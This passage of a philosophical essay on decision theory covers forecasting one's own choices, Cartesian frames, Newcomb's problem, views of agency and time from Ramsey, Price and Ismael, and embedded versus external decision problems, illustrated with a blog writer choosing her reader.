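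So before she uses a forecast of her own choice, she needs to know whether she could settle that choice now. If she could, she should consider it together with the choice it affects. She doesn't have to do this for all 20 choices, only for those that change each other's value. If X added 2 points whoever the reader was, it wouldn't affect whether she should write for Alice or Bob, and a rough guess about its value would do no harm. It may not be obvious in advance which choices need to be combined, and the reply doesn't give a good general method for finding them.

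Another reader added a case in which the difficulty comes from the order of the work. A programmer can build an ambitious version of a project or a modest one. If she is going to build the ambitious version, she should start by redesigning the basic data types. Otherwise, she should improve what she already has. She has to do some of the work to learn which version is worth building, but the right work to do first depends on which version she will build. Considering everything together doesn't help, because she doesn't yet have the information, so she has to guess which version she will build, start on that basis, and be ready to revise the guess.

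The same reader doubted that prediction and decision are always separate, even in theory. A program might be written to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when it can prove that the other player will cooperate. If it plays a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Given enough time to search, both programs find it and cooperate. Each program's prediction about its partner also determines its own move. But if a program defects exactly when it can prove that the other player will defect, then it and its copy both defect, and their predictions come true as well. As with the writer's two forecasts, a prediction can come true without being a good basis for acting.

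### Drawing the boundary in more than one place

When the writer chose her reader, she in effect drew a boundary with the reader on her side and idea X on the other. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides a way to describe and compare such boundaries. A Cartesian frame is one way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. The same world can have many frames, and the paper doesn't assume that any one of them is the correct one.

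Each frame is a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the possible states of the environment, and each cell holds the result. In one of their examples, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and the weather may be rainy, cloudy or sunny. The seaside road is worth 1, 5 or 7 to her depending on the weather, and the highway is worth 5 in any weather. In symbols, a frame over a set *W* of possible worlds is

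$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

where *A* is the set of options, *E* is the set of states of the environment, and *a* · *e* is the world that results from option *a* in state *e*.

The table of blog posts is a frame in which the agent chooses the reader and the environment supplies or withholds X. If the writer swaps the rows and columns, she gets the frame she used for her second choice, in which she decides about X and the reader is given. She can also put both choices on her own side:

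| | The only state of the environment |
|---|---|
| For Alice, with X | 10 |
| For Alice, without X | 4 |
| For Bob, with X | 3 |
| For Bob, without X | 7 |

The four possible posts are the same in all three frames. In the last frame, the writer can get 10 by choosing the first row. In the other two, she can get 10 only if the environment happens to be in the right state.

Garrabrant and colleagues make the relation between frames exact with pairs of functions called morphisms. To get from a frame *C* to a frame *D*, one function, *g*, matches each option in *C* with an option in *D*. The other, *h*, goes backwards and matches each state of *D*'s environment with a state of *C*'s. They have to agree about what happens:

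$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

Here *f* is any state of *D*'s environment, and the star plays the same role in *D* as the dot does in *C*. Let *C* be the frame in which the writer chooses only the reader, and *D* the one in which she has four options. *D*'s environment has only one state, so *h* picks a single column of *C*. If *h* picks "with X", *g* matches "for Alice" with "for Alice, with X", and "for Bob" with "for Bob, with X". If *h* picks "without X", *g* matches them with "for Alice, without X" and "for Bob, without X". So there are two morphisms from *C* to *D*, one for each assumption the writer might make about X.

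There are none from *D* to *C*, because a match for "for Alice, with X" would have to be a choice of reader that gives 10 whether or not the post contains X, and no such choice exists. The writer with four options can do whatever the writer with two could do under either assumption, but not the other way round. Garrabrant and colleagues call a narrower agent of this kind a subagent, as a sales department is a subagent of a company. They also apply the idea to one person over time, so once the writer has committed to Bob, she is a subagent of the writer who hadn't yet decided.

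Frames can also describe the same situation in more or less detail. A coarse description that records only whom the post is for reduces the four rows to two, because rows with identical results count as one option. A person has to choose within a simplified picture of her problem, and Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, wanted to know what guarantees that the best act there would still be best in a fuller picture. In the blog post example, there is no such guarantee. With the writer's forecast filled in, the best choice in the coarse description is Bob, but the best post in the detailed one is for Alice.

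### What a frame takes for granted

In every frame, the agent "can freely choose from a set of available actions". Garrabrant and colleagues call this the most basic building block of the theory. A frame therefore assumes that every action is open to the agent, since it gives each one a definite result for each state of the environment. It doesn't assign probabilities to the actions or explain what causes the agent to pick one. It describes a decision from the inside, and a separate theory has to explain why a particular piece of matter counts as making one.

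The mathematics allows silly answers to that question. For example, one could treat the Earth's atmosphere as an agent that chooses whether to trap sunlight, with the ice sheets as its environment. The table would be a valid frame, but we would learn little by asking what the atmosphere ought to do.

The choice of frame can also determine which option comes out better. The usual table for Newcomb's problem, which Garrabrant and colleagues use as an illustration, has two rows for the player's options and two columns for whether the closed box contains money. Taking both boxes is better in each column. Now suppose that the predictor never makes a mistake, and that we put his prediction on the player's side of the boundary because it depends on the same reasoning as her choice. The new frame has one column, and in it taking only the closed box is better. Causal decision theorists will say that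 the second frame wrongly implies that the player controls the past. The formalism can express both frames but doesn't determine which one she should use.

The fuller theory that Garrabrant published in 2020 gives a clear answer about whether the writer can use two views at once. In this theory, an agent can observe a fact if it can make its choices depend on that fact. This means that for any two options *a* and *b*, the agent also has an option that amounts to "do *a* if the fact holds, and *b* if it doesn't". Suppose that in some state of the environment, one of the writer's options would put X in the post and another would leave it out. If she could observe whether the post contains X, she would also have the option of leaving X out if it is in and putting it in if it is out. The post would then contain X exactly when it doesn't, which is impossible. So within one frame, an agent can't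 observe anything that its own choice affects.

This is another form of the contrary box with two lights. It rules out only a frame in which X is both something the writer can respond to and something she is deciding. She can still treat X as given in one frame and as her own choice in another. It also leaves open whether she can have a credence about X while she decides.

Engineers who build AI agents also have to choose where to draw a boundary. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), most current agents consist of a language model trained to predict text and a surrounding program that stores memories, runs tools, grants permissions and determines when to stop. The two exchange only text or similar symbols, which makes the agent easier to monitor and restrict, but small changes in how the program words or formats its messages can change what the agent does. Designers can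 leave more control to people, or move more of it into the learned system, which may make the agent more robust but harder to oversee. Brains have no such boundary between prediction and the control of movement, which fits Yudkowsky's remark about reused machinery.

### Contingent from where she stands

Some philosophers think that the openness of a choice is a matter of perspective. Ramsey held that a person's present act is a contingency from her own point of view, even if not from anyone else's. If the runner stays in bed, her friend can treat this as a sign that she is short of iron, and she can do the same the following week. While she is deciding, her choice bears only on what comes after it. Huw Price, who has developed this idea in his work on causation and time, thinks people can roughly predict what they will do, but not while they regard themselves as the agent doing it.

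On this view, assuming independence is part of what it is like to decide. That doesn't show that the assumption will benefit her. A program playing against an exact copy of itself also has its own perspective, and it does worse if it assumes independence.

The view also leaves open how much counts as part of the present act. Ramsey allowed a person to treat her future conduct as a question of fact, so the writer may forecast whether she will include X when she gets to that paragraph. But X is a later choice only because she has put it off. If she decides about it now, along with the reader, she no longer has any reason to treat the forecast as given.

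Ismael approaches the subject from physics. *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences* (Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, 2023) describes her as trying to explain how the world looks to an agent inside it, and especially why the future seems open when the past doesn't, without supposing that time itself flows. Part of her explanation is that the world contains many records of the past and few traces of the future. The other part is that what happens around an agent depends on what the agent does, and the agent can make a prediction of its own acts wrong by doing something else, but can't make a record of last week wrong in the same way.

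Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept most of this but doubt that it explains why the future feels open. Ismael stresses that no agent inside the universe could predict everything, even in principle. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that nobody has ever come close to predicting everything in practice, either now or when human minds evolved. If being unable to predict the future makes it seem open, the practical inability is enough to explain the feeling, and the impossibility in principle adds nothing.

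Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also worry that the physical difference between past and future is one of degree. A world with more records of the past than of the future could contain creatures that remember both, but remember far more of the past. Yet to people, the future seems different in kind from the past, rather than like something they remember badly. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think that only further work in psychology and neuroscience could explain how a physical difference of degree comes to seem like a difference in kind.

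They also dispute the idea, which they attribute to both Ismael and Price, that nobody can predict herself while she takes an agent's view of her choice. In their example, Pippa works in Michigan and is considering a job in Hong Kong. She collects a lot of information and thinks hard about it. Her friend Janet is sure that Pippa will stay and wonders why she bothers. During a tea break, Pippa has the same thought about herself, for the same reasons. She then returns to her notes, deliberates further, and decides to stay.

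On their account, one process in Pippa's mind deliberates while another guesses what the first will do. The first can't fully forecast its own result without reaching it, but the second can forecast that result well enough, as long as its guess doesn't affect the first. "Taking the agent's view" would then describe a process rather than a whole person, and one person could easily contain both processes. They suggest that people may differ in how separate these processes are, which might even explain why some find it more natural than others to think that time flows. This is a conjecture, as they have no data on it yet, but the tea break is familiar enough to count against the claim that a person has to be in one state or the other.

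Pippa's forecast meets the condition that the guess should have no effect, since it leaves the merits of the two jobs unchanged, and so it does her no harm. The writer's forecast harmed her because it led her to choose Bob, and writing for Bob made X a bad idea. The effect is easy to miss because it came through a separate choice and because X really was a bad idea by the time she considered it.

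But the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Pippa's forecast could affect her thinking and still be correct, just as a man who loves paella can read that he will order it and then do so. She can also use the forecast in other decisions. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller mention someone who renews an expensive visa because she will probably decide to stay, although the arguments she has considered so far seem to favour leaving. Suppose the renewal costs $4,000, and letting the visa lapse would cost $20,000 if she stayed. If her credence that she will stay is 0.9, not renewing has an expected cost of $18,000. She should renew if that credence is above 0.2.

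She can't avoid the forecast by settling everything at once, as the writer could, because the visa office needs an answer before she has finished thinking. Renewing keeps her choice open. If she decides on Hong Kong after all, she loses only the fee, and the job there is as good as before. Letting the visa lapse would have been riskier, because it would have made staying much more expensive and pushed her towards Hong Kong whatever she thought of the two jobs. Someone who has to act on a forecast of her own unfinished decision is better off choosing the act that interferes least with that decision.

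### Deciding inside a problem and judging from outside it

A person facing a decision can also ask which way of deciding works best. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes an agent who faces a problem from an assessor who stands outside it and compares how well different agents do. This differs from the outside view of a decision because the assessor isn't predicting what anyone will do. For example, an assessor can compare a player who takes one box with a player who takes both without knowing which of them will play.

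The distinction matters because an agent inside a problem may know how it makes decisions. Suppose it knows that it always picks the option with the highest expected utility. The agent can use this rule to evaluate its options, but the fact that it follows the rule is also a fact about the world, one that affects what it will do later and how any copies of it will behave. For an assessor outside the problem, the same rule is only a standard for judging others.

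The post uses this to answer the complaint that the smoking lesion problem seems to contradict itself. In the problem, people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. But if everyone followed evidential decision theory and had the same information, they would all make the same choice, unless the two options were exactly tied. People with the lesion would then smoke no more than people without it, so there would be no correlation to mislead the theory. The problem makes sense if an assessor uses evidential decision theory to judge a population of people who smoke or abstain for their own reasons.

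Something similar applies to an agent built so that it is certain to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The post suggests that it hardly makes sense to ask how much this agent would have won by taking both, since it would have to be a different agent to do so. From outside, one can simply look at an agent that does take both. Commenters discussed whether this is true only of agents that take one box. An agent whose program makes it take both could, in the same sense, never have taken one. Only one act fits a deterministic agent's program, so anyone who finds the question meaningless for one such agent should find it meaningless for all.

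An agent can use both views because they answer different questions, which need different comparisons. A planning program has to compare its own options to produce any output. A programmer choosing between that planner and another compares what the two would achieve. Neither comparison can replace the other, because the planner can't choose a plan just from knowing that similar planners usually do well, and the programmer can't tell which planner is better from the scores each gives its own plans.

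The blog writer can do both jobs, at different times. Before she starts her next post, she can look back at the last eleven as an assessor would and ask how she has been choosing. If she always picks the reader first, on the assumption that she will cut anything unusual, she has probably missed some posts worth 10. She can then make it a rule to sketch a version for each reader, with whatever ideas suit that reader best, before she chooses between them. Once she has both sketches, she still has to compare them to decide whether to write for Alice or Bob.
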